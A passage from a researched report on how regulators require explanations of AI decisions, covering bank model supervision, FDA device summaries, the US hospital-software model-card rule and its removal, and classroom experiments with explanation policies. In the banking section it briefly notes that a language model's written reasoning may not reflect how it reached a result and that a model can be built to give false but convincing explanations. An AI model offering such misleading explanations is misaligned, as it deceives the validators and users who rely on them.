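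Schuett and colleagues expected principles for frontier AI to become more detailed as good practice emerged. The banking supervisors had 15 years of practice to draw on but wrote something looser, citing supervisory experience and industry feedback. British regulators have kept the 2023 text and, Financial Institutions News reports, intended to build on it in 2026. They say they deliberately included factors relevant to AI, though the principles apply to any technology.

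### Why complex models strain the guidance

The Financial Stability Institute, an arm of the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, helps supervisors apply international standards. In its paper *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that banks would struggle to meet existing guidance when using complex AI models, for several reasons.

The most basic problem is that nobody can conclusively trace a deep neural network's result to combinations of its inputs. Large language models also choose each next word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Newer ones write out their reasoning, but that text does not necessarily reflect how the model reached its conclusion, so a validator who accepted it as documentation might be relying on a plausible but inaccurate account.

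Risk ratings add to the difficulty, because banks must examine risky models more closely and complexity raises a model's rating. The demand for explanation is therefore greatest for the models that are hardest to explain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues remark on the irony, though a cautious supervisor would also want more explanation for these models.

Another difficulty is that a bank that buys a model may never learn how the supplier trained it. The 2011 American guidance and Japan's principles let the bank adjust its validation, for instance by testing how the results respond to different inputs. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter and requires a bank to treat a bought model it does not fully understand as unfit for purpose. Applied literally, that would rule out most uses of large language models. It is the clearest of these rules and probably the one that would prevent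 the largest number of useful systems.

Some guidelines set out a process for approving changes to a model but do not specify what counts as a change when the model updates itself as new data arrive. Most guidelines also fail to distinguish between audiences, such as board members, validators and customers.

Banks can use post-hoc explanation tools for models they cannot interpret directly. As with credit refusals, these explanations may be inaccurate, and there is no agreed way to check them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also warn that a small change in the input can produce a very different explanation, that an explanation may not hold for a wider population, and that someone can build a model to produce false but convincing explanations.

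They suggest using several tools together. Their warnings come from published research and do not show how often each failure happens. Since the best tools in FinRegLab's tests worked even on complex credit models, the warnings are a better reason to test tools than to reject them. Those tests did not cover large language models.

### A proposed trade-off

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors first require a bank to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for example by showing how much better it performs across varied scenarios. The bank would also set explainability standards for each use, with stricter ones where a decision affects customers or a mistake could have serious consequences, and record how each important model meets them.

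More controversially, a supervisor could let a bank use a model that falls short of the standard, if the shortfall is limited and the model's performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler ones. The bank would have to compensate with other safeguards. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest continuous monitoring, better control of data, human oversight, and frequent tests of whether results stay stable, some of them by outsiders. Automatic "circuit breakers" would halt the model in extreme conditions, and for the most sensitive uses the bank would have to be ready to withdraw it quickly.

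They are warier of models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses. One option is to allow complex models only for certain types of lending. Another is a stricter output floor. Under Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital, a bank's own models cannot reduce its overall requirement below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. In simplified form, with invented capital figures and a hypothetical stricter floor of 85%:

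| | Capital required |
|---|---|
| Standard method | £100 million |
| The bank's own model | £60 million |
| After the 72.5% floor | £72.5 million |
| After an 85% floor | £85 million |

With the stricter floor, the model saves the bank £15 million instead of £27.5 million. The bank still has a reason to develop the model, but a hidden fault would do less damage to the bank's safety. The floor limits the harm without requiring anyone to explain the model. It has no obvious equivalent for a refused borrower, because a loan application is either approved or refused.

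### Objections to the trade-off

In many cases, banks may not need to trade explainability for accuracy. In a 2023 report cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute said that complex models do not always predict better than interpretable ones. Requiring banks to compare a complex model with a simpler one would partly address this, but the bank runs the comparison and could choose a weak simpler model. A supervisor would need skilled staff to notice, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues admit that training them is not trivial.

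A deeper objection is that good performance can come from the same fault that an explanation would reveal. In the missed-payments example, a simple model that assumes risk rises with each missed payment would predict the guaranteed loans badly. The machine-learning model would beat it on past data because it had learned the misleading pattern, and the bank could cite that result to justify a waiver. Testing on varied scenarios would help only if the bank had repayment records for similar people without guarantors, which it lacks because it never lent to them. Performance is a reasonable substitute for explanation when future cases resemble past ones, but a supervisor often needs the explanation to find out whether they do.

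Human oversight is also a doubtful safeguard here, since a reviewer who cannot tell why a model reached a result has little basis for overruling it. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, thought keeping overall accountability was more important than having a human in the loop. Emphasising who answers for a model's mistakes does not help anyone detect them.

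Supervisors could waive only their own expectations, so a bank with a waiver would still have to meet any legal duty to give accurate reasons to applicants it refuses.

Banks and insurers seem to want supervisors to say more clearly what they will accept without writing it into a rule, much as the firms consulted on the 2020 ICO guidance did. regalert.today's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), on meetings that British regulators held in late 2025, reports that cautious risk departments and traditional validation were slowing AI adoption, and that participants wanted updated expectations on testing and outcomes. Yet banks and insurers at the PRA's roundtables saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

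Nobody has tested the proposal in practice, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues speak for themselves, not for the Bank for International Settlements.

### What UK firms report

The best regular evidence on practice comes from joint surveys by the Bank of England and the FCA. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covers 118 firms, including 50 UK banks. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) followed in October 2026, and its main figures appear in DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

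| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196, of which 105 answered every part |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems supplied by third parties | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of the systems firms rated most important | 35% | 53% |

In 2024, 55% of the reported uses of AI involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of these were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system made a range of decisions but humans oversaw the critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous. The 2026 survey asked about AI agents, which 80% of the firms answering in full had introduced, mostly to support people's decisions. Only 2% of these firms had given agents broad autonomy, but this figure can't be compared directly with the 2024 one because it counts firms rather than uses. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive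 tasks such as approving outcomes for customers.

These shares are a poor guide to how many people receive automated decisions, because a credit model that handles a million applications counts as one use, and so does a tool that summarises a legal department's contracts.

In 2024, 46% of firms reported only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used, largely because they had bought models from other companies. Another 34% claimed a "complete understanding", though some of them probably overestimated how much they understood. 81% of the firms using AI used at least one explainability method, and more than half used three or more. The most common methods were rankings of which inputs matter most overall (72%) and SHAP values (64%). Evidently, many firms used these methods without, by their own account, fully understanding their models.

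If suppliers account for most of the problem, it may well be growing, since more than half of the systems that firms rated most important in 2026 were bought from suppliers. A third of respondents that year named poor visibility into external systems as a constraint on using them. Supervisors can press a bank to understand its model, but the supplier holds much of the information the bank needs. The summary of the late-2025 roundtables lists minimum standards for AI suppliers among the ways to speed up adoption.

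The 2026 survey also found that 94% of the firms that answered in full had a firm-wide policy, set of principles or standard for AI. Only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems, both of which are ordinary parts of managing model risk.

### How much credit supervision deserves

The wide use of explainability methods is hard to attribute to the PRA's principles, which had been in force for only about six months when the 2024 results came out and did not cover many respondents, such as insurers and payment firms. Banks also have their own reasons to want explanations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that firms are wary of using models without knowing how they work, and a lender loses money on a faulty credit model whether or not anyone supervises the lender.

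The surveys cannot separate these causes. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that participation is voluntary. Firms also assess themselves. The regulators caution against direct comparisons between years because the respondents and the questions changed. The rise from 75% to 86% could partly reflect who chose to answer.

The complaints from the roundtables are better evidence that supervision affects what banks do. Firms would be unlikely to describe validation as slowing AI down if it were only paperwork. This suggests supervision has made banks more careful about which models they use, although some of that caution would exist anyway. The complaints do not show that banks' explanations improved.

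Even a specialist supervisor can leave firms unsure what it expects. In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision and its testing schemes. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) says the aim is to help firms apply existing rules to AI. *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the FCA had found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026).

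Banks already keep validation reports under SS1/23, which record what a validator could not explain about a model and what the bank did next. The PRA could compare a sample of reports from before May 2024 with a recent sample and publish the totals without naming any bank. It would then know whether validators now reject or change more models because nobody could explain them, which a survey of firms' opinions cannot establish.

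## Medical devices: transparency before and after the 2021 principles

A bank's validation reports stay between the bank and its supervisor, so outsiders cannot see whether they have improved. By contrast, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device, it publishes a summary of the evidence. It has done this for more than a thousand devices that use AI, most of which read medical images. Researchers have compared summaries from before and after regulators issued principles on transparency. Nobody appears to have made a similar comparison for the UK's 2020 guidance.

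### What the principles ask for

On 27 October 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) issued ten principles for companies developing medical devices that use machine learning. The MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021) covers a device's whole life, from choosing representative patients for studies to monitoring performance after release.

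Under the ninth principle, users, who may be clinicians or patients, should receive "clear, essential information" about a device. This includes its intended use, its performance for relevant groups of patients, the "characteristics of the data used to train and test the model", the inputs it accepts, its known limitations, and how to read its display and fit it into clinical work. Users should also be told about updates and "the basis for decision-making when available". Under the seventh principle, developers should consider whether people can interpret the output, and should focus on how well the clinician and the device perform together.

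A company cannot tell from this which document should contain the information, how much is enough, or who will check.

The three regulators expanded on the subject in *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (MHRA, June 2024), which adds patients treated with a device, hospital administrators and insurers to the audience. It recommends disclosing known biases, patient groups that the data represent poorly, and the confidence intervals around a device's results. It defines "logic" as "information about how an output or result was reached", and calls sharing the logic valuable "when this information is available and easily understood". A company therefore has little logic to disclose if nobody can interpret its neural network. The regulators describe the whole text as "considerations".

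### A score for 1,012 summaries

Researchers scored 1,012 summaries of AI devices that the FDA approved or cleared between 1970 and December 2024. They checked each summary for 17 categories of information about how the company developed its model and how well the model performed. The average score was 3.3 out of 17.

Summaries published after the 2021 principles scored 0.88 points higher than earlier ones (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.23). The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. If about half the summaries came after the principles, the average rose from roughly 2.9 to 3.7, and a typical recent summary still left out 13 of the 17 categories. Across the whole period, nearly half of the devices had no reported clinical study, and more than half had no reported measure of performance.

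Those missing figures matter because a clinician needs them to interpret a warning. Take an invented tool that checks chest scans for cancer and correctly flags 90% of the cancers, a figure called its sensitivity. A hospital uses it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 have cancer. The value of a flag then depends on the tool's specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears:

| Specificity | Cancers flagged | Healthy people flagged | Chance that a flag means cancer |
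|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 80% | 90 | 1,980 | 4% |

A radiologist who knows only the sensitivity cannot tell whether the tool is right about one flag in six or one in 23.

### How much of the rise the principles explain

Reporting improved after October 2021, but the comparison cannot show that the principles caused this. Summaries might have become more detailed anyway as hospitals, journals and FDA reviewers learned what to ask about AI. The devices also changed over the period, and newer kinds of products may come with more data regardless of the principles.

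The researchers could use summaries of devices without AI, which the principles do not address, as a comparison group, scoring them on the items that apply to any device. Suppose those summaries improved by 0.6 points (an invented figure) over the same years and the AI summaries improved by 0.88 on the same items. Then only about 0.3 points could be due to the principles or anything else specific to AI. Yearly averages would also help, because a steady climb from 2015 would suggest an existing trend, while a jump in 2023 would be easier to credit to the principles.

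Other errors could hide an effect of the principles. Companies had already designed and tested many of the devices that the FDA cleared in 2022, so the principles came too late to affect what those companies could report. A company might also have followed the ninth principle by giving hospitals a better manual, which would not change the public summary.

Whatever caused the rise, transparency was still low after the principles were published. Compliance with the principles was also hard to check, because they included no list of criteria for scoring a device. The researchers had to devise the 17 categories themselves, and a company with a low score could reply that the regulators had never asked for half of them.

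### What 691 devices left out

A second study examined all 691 AI devices that the FDA cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. Most of them must also be in the larger sample, so the two studies are not independent evidence, but the second reports the gaps item by item.

| Information | Devices whose summary lacked it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 46.7% |
| Training sample size | 53.3% |
| Sensitivity | 76.0% |
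| Specificity | 78.0% |
| Any assessment of bias | 91.3% |
| Demographic make-up of the patients studied | 95.5% |

Only six devices reported data from a randomised trial, and only three reported what happened to patients.

This team also compared devices cleared before 2021 with later ones:

| What companies reported | Before 2021 | 2021 to July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Test or validation data available online | 1.6% | 28.4% |
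| An assessment of demographic bias | 2.5% | 19.3% |
| When the study collected its data | 39.4% | 52.4% |
| Measures of efficacy | 23.8% | 35.8% |
| A related peer-reviewed paper | 43.7% | 31.9% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 36.8% | 13.4% |

The rise in bias assessments is the best sign that the principles had some effect, because the regulators had asked for representative data and for performance figures by subgroup. Yet four in five recent devices still had no bias assessment, and safety reporting fell by almost two-thirds. The principles encouraged openness, so they are unlikely to have caused that fall. A change in the mix of devices is a more plausible cause, and it could equally explain some of the gains. The comparison also splits the devices ten months too early, so the later group includes some that the FDA cleared before the principles existed.

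The team also found that users had reported injuries, malfunctions or other problems with 7.1% of the older devices but only 2.0% of the newer ones. The newer devices might be safer, but hospitals had also used them for fewer years, so this before-and-after comparison could mislead.

The legal route to market probably influences reporting more than the principles do. Of the 691 devices, 668 went through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA does not require new clinical evidence for every such device, so a company may have no trial to describe. Companies reported a safety assessment for 27% of these devices, compared with 55% of the 20 that went through De Novo, the process for new types of device. Twenty is a small number, and new types of device may be tested more anyway, but the pattern suggests that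 companies report more when they need the evidence for authorisation.

Both studies counted what appears in public documents, but the FDA sees more than it publishes. The study of 691 devices also looked at the instructions supplied with each device and found nothing there that was usable in its analysis.

### The evidence in 2026

The record has grown since then, but the main gap remains. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues searched trial registers and medical journals for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* reports that only 2.5% of the 1,357 devices, or about 34, had a link to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. Twelve had posted results. Three studies examined outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

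Abulibdeh's team did not test the principles, and a search of trial registers will miss studies that companies never registered. But unlike the earlier research, the search does not depend on what companies chose to put in their FDA summaries. A device with a thin summary could still have had a good trial published in a journal, but very few did.

AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports the researchers' caution that a lack of public evidence does not prove the FDA is neglecting its job. The agency also receives reports from manufacturers, but clinicians cannot read them, which the researchers regard as a separate problem. They want the FDA to require companies to preregister prospective trials for devices in its middle and highest risk classes. They also suggest that insurers pay according to demonstrated benefit, which would give companies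 a commercial reason to publish.

The FDA has moved towards more detailed advice, as Schuett and colleagues expected principles-based regimes to do. *From Bench to Bedside* describes the agency's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which recommends in detail what companies should submit about risk, data management and performance, and how they should monitor a device in use. Both studies of FDA summaries cover earlier periods, so neither could measure the guidance's effect.

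### Reporting a test and explaining a result

All of this evidence concerns how companies built and tested their devices, or what happened after release. Such information belongs in a general explanation of a device. Neither team that studied the summaries checked whether a device gives the radiologist a reason for a particular result, or whether a patient ever hears one.

In the chest scan example, the radiologist can use the tool's sensitivity and specificity to judge how much to trust its flags in general. An outline around the suspicious area shows her why the tool flagged this scan. If the outline surrounds a clip left by an old operation, she can dismiss the flag. A company could publish excellent test results for a tool that never draws an outline, or sell a tool that draws convincing outlines but has barely been tested in trials.

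The closest evidence on a device's logic comes from another review of AI devices, in which only 55.8% had any algorithm details disclosed beyond generic terms. Even those details might not be enough for a clinician to understand why the device flagged a patient. Experiments with an eye-screening system address this question more directly because they examine explanations themselves.

The gap in test reporting may still matter more to patients. Most jurors in the English citizens' juries preferred accuracy to an explanation in medicine, but they knew how accurate each system was. Patients can make that choice only if someone has measured the accuracy and disclosed it.

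### A fixed list for hospital software

American regulators also tried a rule for the predictive tools often included in hospitals' patient record software. These tools include alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and scores for the risk that a patient will soon be readmitted. Many of them fall outside the FDA's review of devices. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the federal certification programme for record software, finalised the rule in December 2023.

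Certification is formally voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some programmes run by Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme mainly for older people. Certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. The government wanted clinicians to have the same basic information about every algorithm, so they could judge whether it was fair, valid, effective and safe.

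Since January 2025, vendors of certified software that includes a predictive tool have had to show users 31 facts about it, which ONC calls "source attributes" and most people call a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a health care blog, summarises what they cover. The list overlaps a good deal with the ninth device principle:

| Subject | 2021 device principles | Software rule |
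|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended use | Intended use and patient population |
| Performance | For appropriate subgroups | How well the tool performs and how the vendor validated it |
| Data | Characteristics of training and test data | What data the tool learned from |
| Limits | Known limitations | Known limits and risks |
| Origin | Not mentioned | Who built the tool and who paid for it |
| After release | Updates | How the vendor will maintain and monitor the tool |
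| Reasons for one patient's result | "When available" | Not among the subjects |
| Force | Voluntary | A condition of certification |

The rule does much better than the principles on the action test, because a vendor can work through the 31 items and know when it has finished. It also does better on the checking test, because an outsider can open the card and see which entries are blank, though a vendor could still write a vague entry. Neither text covers explanations of individual decisions. The rule also did not directly help patients, since vendors had to open the cards only to "a limited set of identified users", as Healthcare Dive reported.

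### How the list came to an end

ONC proposed dropping the cards in December 2025, less than a year after the requirement took effect. The law firm Reed Smith's summary, *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* advised vendors to leave their cards in place until the change was final.

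ONC published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October 2026. It had proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it ended the requirement for cards as planned. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, and vendors must provide the cards until then.

Nonalgorithmic reports that the agency gave three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Vendors seemed content with the outcome. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record software, welcomed several of the certification changes, although its statement does not mention the cards.

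A large majority of the public comments on the cards opposed removing them. Some pointed out that the cards mainly served the hospital staff who choose, buy and check software, rather than clinicians at the bedside. Both sides can be right about who opened the cards, because a nurse answering a sepsis alert at 3 a.m. has no time to read about training data, while a committee deciding whether to switch the alert on might read every line. A better test than how often clinicians opened a card would be whether hospitals rejected, adjusted or monitored a tool because of something on it. The agency ended the requirement after less than two years, which left little time to find out.

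Some hospitals would have struggled to use the cards. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites one survey in which 70.7% of hospitals that had adopted predictive AI tested its accuracy and 56.9% tested it for bias. In another, only 44% carried out their own bias assessment on models from their record vendor. These surveys do not show what hospitals did with the cards, but they suggest that many hospitals depend on the vendor's own account of a tool and would lose the most if they could no longer get one.

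Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their contracts. A large hospital group can probably insist on that, but a small rural hospital may not have the bargaining power or a lawyer to draft the clause. Separate negotiations are also wasteful. If 500 hospitals each spent $2,000 (an invented figure) negotiating for a card, they would spend $1 million in total on a document that the vendor needs to write only once. Kaplow's reasoning favours a rule in that situation, provided the list contains what hospitals need.

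The list was binding, but ONC had written it by regulation and could remove it the same way, which took ten months. The American duty to explain credit refusals would be harder to remove because it comes from an Act of Congress.

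## Experiments on how the wording and enforcement of a policy change explanations

The device principles and the rule for hospital software differed in legal force and scope as well as in wording. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, Yale University and other American institutions wrote their own explanation policies, gave different versions to different developers and compared the results.

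### Ten weeks of drafting

In *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues (2024) first wanted to know whether anyone could write a policy clear enough for developers to follow. Two undergraduates did most of the work over ten weeks. One had studied sociology and health policy, the other computer science, and each had a professor and a doctoral student as advisers.

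For seven weeks the sociology student drafted a policy on explaining AI decisions, and the computer science student tried to comply with it. She produced explanations for models that predicted heart disease, sepsis or loan defaults from public data, along with evidence that the explanations complied with the policy. The whole team then discussed what had gone wrong, and the sociology student revised the draft.

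In the early weeks she also tried to cheat. Once she trained a sepsis model on lopsided data, which biased its predictions, and then described the bias as a design choice. She wrote that older people get sepsis more often, so the model gave great weight to age in patients over 50 and ignored it in younger ones. Her colleagues suspected a problem and exposed it by asking questions. They kept spotting evasive, rambling or oddly short explanations, even while they disagreed about what made a good one. Nahar and colleagues suggest that regulators could do the same. That is plausible, but her colleagues read only a few explanations a week and could question the writer, which most regulators cannot do.

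Several clauses failed, usually because they were too loose or too tight:

| What the draft required | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A plain-language statement of the AI tool's presence and "general functional nature" | The engineer could write that AI was in use and name the model, which was not plain language, and did not know what else to add |
| The method used for scoring confidence in each case | This could mean the model's own score, the explanation tool's score or overall accuracy, and some methods produce no meaningful score |
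| "Industry best practices" in place of a named measure | The industry had not agreed on any |
| A "concise, precise, and non-technical" explanation | Nobody could tell how technical was too technical |
| At most three lines of 12-point type | The engineer could not fit in enough information, and the limit ruled out pictures |

The three-line limit passes the action test and the checking test, because a developer knows exactly how to obey it and an inspector could easily check it. But it made the explanations worse, and they became longer and easier to understand after the sociology student dropped the limit.

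Other problems came from each side's unstated assumptions. For a model that predicted heart disease, the engineer's first explanation named age and sex as the key factors. The policy side much preferred a later one with a chart that also showed cholesterol, because a patient can do something about cholesterol, though no clause had mentioned factors a patient can change. The engineer had also assumed that explanations of a loan model were for loan officers, until her colleagues asked what the bank would tell a customer it had refused.

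The early drafts dealt mostly with data and fairness, the subjects that dominate public debate about AI. The sociology student did not start asking directly until week five how developers would make sure that users understood a decision in their own case. In week six the team concluded that nobody can answer that from a chart or a reading-level score, so someone has to show the explanation to people and test what they understood.

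The week-seven draft was far more specific than the first. It stated a purpose and distinguished people who use a tool from people affected by its results. Users would get a guide written at an eighth-grade reading level (age 13 or 14), with an example of good use and one of misuse. Affected people would learn that AI was involved, roughly how it works, who used it, what it decided, which significant personal data it used and how to report a mistake. But the draft did not require proof that any of these explanations worked.

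The team was encouraged that two students could get this far in under two months. However, they ended with several drafts for different settings rather than a single policy, because the right content depended on the explanation's purpose and readers. They also reached agreement by meeting twice a week, whereas a company that downloads a policy has only the text. The next experiment tested what developers do with the text alone.

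### Six versions of one policy

Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, ran two experiments with 194 graduate students in a course on software engineering and machine learning. Most already had experience in these fields. In the first experiment's class, 63% had worked as data scientists and 51% as software engineers, whether in a job, internship or research post, and 29% had held an industry job in one of those fields.

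The students had to explain an imaginary low-cost device that screens people for diabetic retinopathy, a diabetic eye disease that can lead to blindness. Nurses or volunteers would photograph a patient's eye in a mobile clinic or at home, and a model would use the photo and the patient's age and gender to rate the disease from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). The researchers supplied a working model and asked for web pages with two kinds of explanation, a general one for something like a handbook and one for a particular diagnosis. The students also had to assess their own compliance with the policy and give evidence for it. They each spent about eight hours on the work, after four hours of classes that mostly covered post-hoc explanation tools.

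In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned each of 124 students one of six versions of the policy. The policy was either short or long, and it stated one of two purposes, "to preserve the dignity of individuals" or "to enable effective human-AI collaboration", or no purpose. The short version was a single sentence from the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding White House document from 2022. It called for plain-language documentation that described the system, gave notice of its use, named whoever was responsible for it, and explained its results in a clear, timely and accessible way. The long version added a detailed list, much of it close to the week-seven draft.

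The researchers expected the long version to raise compliance because students could use it as a checklist. It made little difference:

| Requirement | Which version contained it | What students did |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the system in general | Both | Most did, with either version |
| Name the organisation responsible | Both, in the opening sentence | Almost nobody did |
| Explain results in accessible language | Both, with a reading level in the long one | Mostly failed, with either version |
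| Give evidence that the model is accurate | Long only | Common with either version |
| State the personal data used | Long only | Rare with either version |
| Describe limits, remedies and how to report harm | Long only | Rare, but more common with the long version |

The students mostly reported what engineers would report without being asked. Tjaden (2025), in *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations*, a short paper on the same experiment, counted accuracy tests in 81% of the general explanations and tests of fairness or performance by subgroup in 50%. The detailed list got more students to mention the limits of the device and ways to report harm, but it had no visible effect on how they wrote. The instruction to write for an eighth-grader did not make the language more accessible.

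The stated purpose had no measurable effect on compliance. Students told to support human-AI collaboration discussed the device's limits somewhat more, but the researchers generally could not tell from an explanation which purpose its writer had been given.

The experiment had 67 students on the short version and 57 on the long one, enough to reliably detect only a gap of about 25 percentage points or more. A large benefit from detail is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible. Some students also compared their policies with each other's, which could have hidden part of a difference. The missing name of the responsible organisation may be a less serious failing than it looks, because students may have seen little point in naming a company for a device that did not exist.

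### Who claimed that the explanation worked

Tjaden reports that 58% of students with the short policy claimed their explanation was effective for the purpose, compared with 28% of those with the long one. This was unexpected because the long policy required evidence that the documentation served the policy's purpose, while the short one did not mention such evidence.

Tjaden suggests that a short text leaves more room for the purpose to influence the work, or that the purpose gets lost among the long list of requirements. Another possibility is that it is easy to claim an explanation works when nobody has asked for proof, and students whose policy required evidence may have noticed that they had none. In that case the lower figure reflects greater honesty, and the long policy did some good even though the count of claims makes it look harmful. The data cannot settle this. Nearly a third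 of the students had no stated purpose, so any claim of serving it is hard to interpret.

Either way, the students tended to claim that they had complied when they had not, usually in blanket statements with little evidence. The researchers agreed with them more often when they admitted a failing than when they claimed success. Few students recognised that they might need a study to know whether a patient would understand the page, though asking a friend to read it would have been a first step. Regulators often rely on organisations' own accounts of compliance, as the ICO did on human oversight.

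### When grades depended on compliance

In the second experiment, 70 students received the detailed policy and the teachers graded them on whether they followed it. The researchers also specified the readers this time. The general explanation was a handbook for nurses and volunteers, and the individual one was a handout for patients.

Compliance rose on most items, but only 14 of the 70 students (20%) stated which personal data the device used, and 47.1% gave a way to report harm. Both were easy to include. The device used a photograph, an age and a gender, which one sentence could have covered. The students had marks at stake, so those who left that sentence out probably had not read the list closely or did not see why a patient would care.

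The second experiment did not include the requirement to name the responsible organisation, and compliance with it did not change. The researchers take this as a sign that grading caused the improvements on other items, since a class that was simply better would presumably have improved on this one too. The argument has some force, but it rests on one item that almost nobody in either class satisfied. The researchers also did not randomly assign students to graded and ungraded work, and only the second class was told who the readers were, so some of the improvement may have come from knowing the audience.

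### How the explanations failed

The researchers then put compliance aside and asked whether a nurse or patient could use what the students had written. They judged almost all of it likely to be incomprehensible to its readers, and sorted the faults into four groups:

| Fault | How common, across both experiments | Effect of grading |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless or technically wrong, even to an expert | 7% of individual and 12% of general explanations | No meaningful change |
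| Needs knowledge of machine learning | 88% of all solutions | No improvement |
| Needs medical knowledge that patients lack | 22% of individual explanations for patients | No significant change |
| Ignores how and why people would use the device | 66% of participants | Better, especially in the general explanations |

Outright errors were the least common fault. One student printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels in the eye photograph as a list of numbers that no one could interpret.

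The most common fault was that students wrote for other engineers. Tjaden found that 85% of the students in the first experiment used LIME or a similar tool, Anchors, both of which mark the parts of a picture that most influenced the result. In almost half of the individual explanations in the two experiments, the student showed a marked picture without explaining why the marked areas mattered. Others wrote about "confusion matrices", which engineers use to count a model's right and wrong answers, or explained at length how their explanation tool worked. A nurse would have learned more from the device's sensitivity and specificity, two measures that clinicians already know.

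Some students gave patients medical terms such as "neovascularization", the growth of new blood vessels, without defining them. Many described the model well but overlooked how it would be used in the clinic. For example, they reported that it was less accurate for certain groups but didn't advise nurses to take more care with those patients. Few patient handouts explained what the result meant or what to do next.

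Grading helped with this last fault, probably because students had to list harms and ways of reporting them, which is hard to do without picturing the device in use. But it helped the handbook far more than the handout. In the graded experiment, 24.3% of the handbooks still focused on the model at the expense of its setting, compared with 78.6% of the patient handouts.

A few students did much better. One handout gave the patient's details and diagnosis, explained in two sentences that new blood vessels were growing in the retina and could cause blindness, and ended: "Please seek urgent medical attention from an eye care specialist." It had no marked-up picture and no explanation of the model. It would have been useful to a patient, but it would not have helped her find out whether the device had used the wrong age.

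The students' reflections suggest that many knew plain language was hard to write but did not see it as their job. One wrote that "perfect English and documentation skills aren't typically required of software experts". Others worried that simple wording would lose important information. The students seldom complained that the policy was ambiguous, which counts against the theory that vague drafting is the main obstacle.

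### How much the classroom can show

The researchers chose students partly because no company would lend them 194 developers for a day each. Early-career developers are common in industry, and the students had studied explainability more recently than most of their future colleagues. But they had no training in diabetic retinopathy and nobody to test a draft on, whereas a company selling an eye-screening device would employ people who know the disease and would normally have clinicians to consult. The students' results are probably closer to what a small software firm would produce than to what a medical device maker would. However, the explanations that came with one commercial screening device were also limited.

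Grades may motivate people more or less than a regulator would. Companies can face injunctions or fines, which might make real enforcement stronger than the loss of a few marks. But a teacher reads every submission, whereas the ICO will never see most of the refusal letters that British employers send. The grading scheme also gave credit for items on the list, so students had no reason to make the handout clearer than the list required. A regulator that tested explanations on patients, and penalised companies when patients misunderstood them, would be enforcing patients' understanding rather than a list of required items.

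No nurse or patient read the students' pages either. The researchers judged for themselves what counted as a fault, drawing on interviews with regulators, clinicians and patients and on two years of visits to diabetes conferences. They acknowledge that they may be stricter than ordinary readers. Judging compliance was not straightforward, even with a written scoring guide. The researchers used a language model to recheck seven of the requirements in the first experiment, reviewed every disagreement, and corrected 92 of 868 scores, or about one in nine. Inspectors with less time would presumably make more mistakes.

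The experiments also tested only one form of detail, the long policy's list of subjects that an explanation had to cover. The students did not receive a model handout to adapt, like the sample forms American lenders receive for credit refusals, or worked advice like the ICO's 130 pages. A good template might have helped a student with no special talent for imagining patients to write the two useful sentences about blood vessels, though this is untested. A template written for eye screening would also be of no use to a recruiter.

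### The same policies on paper

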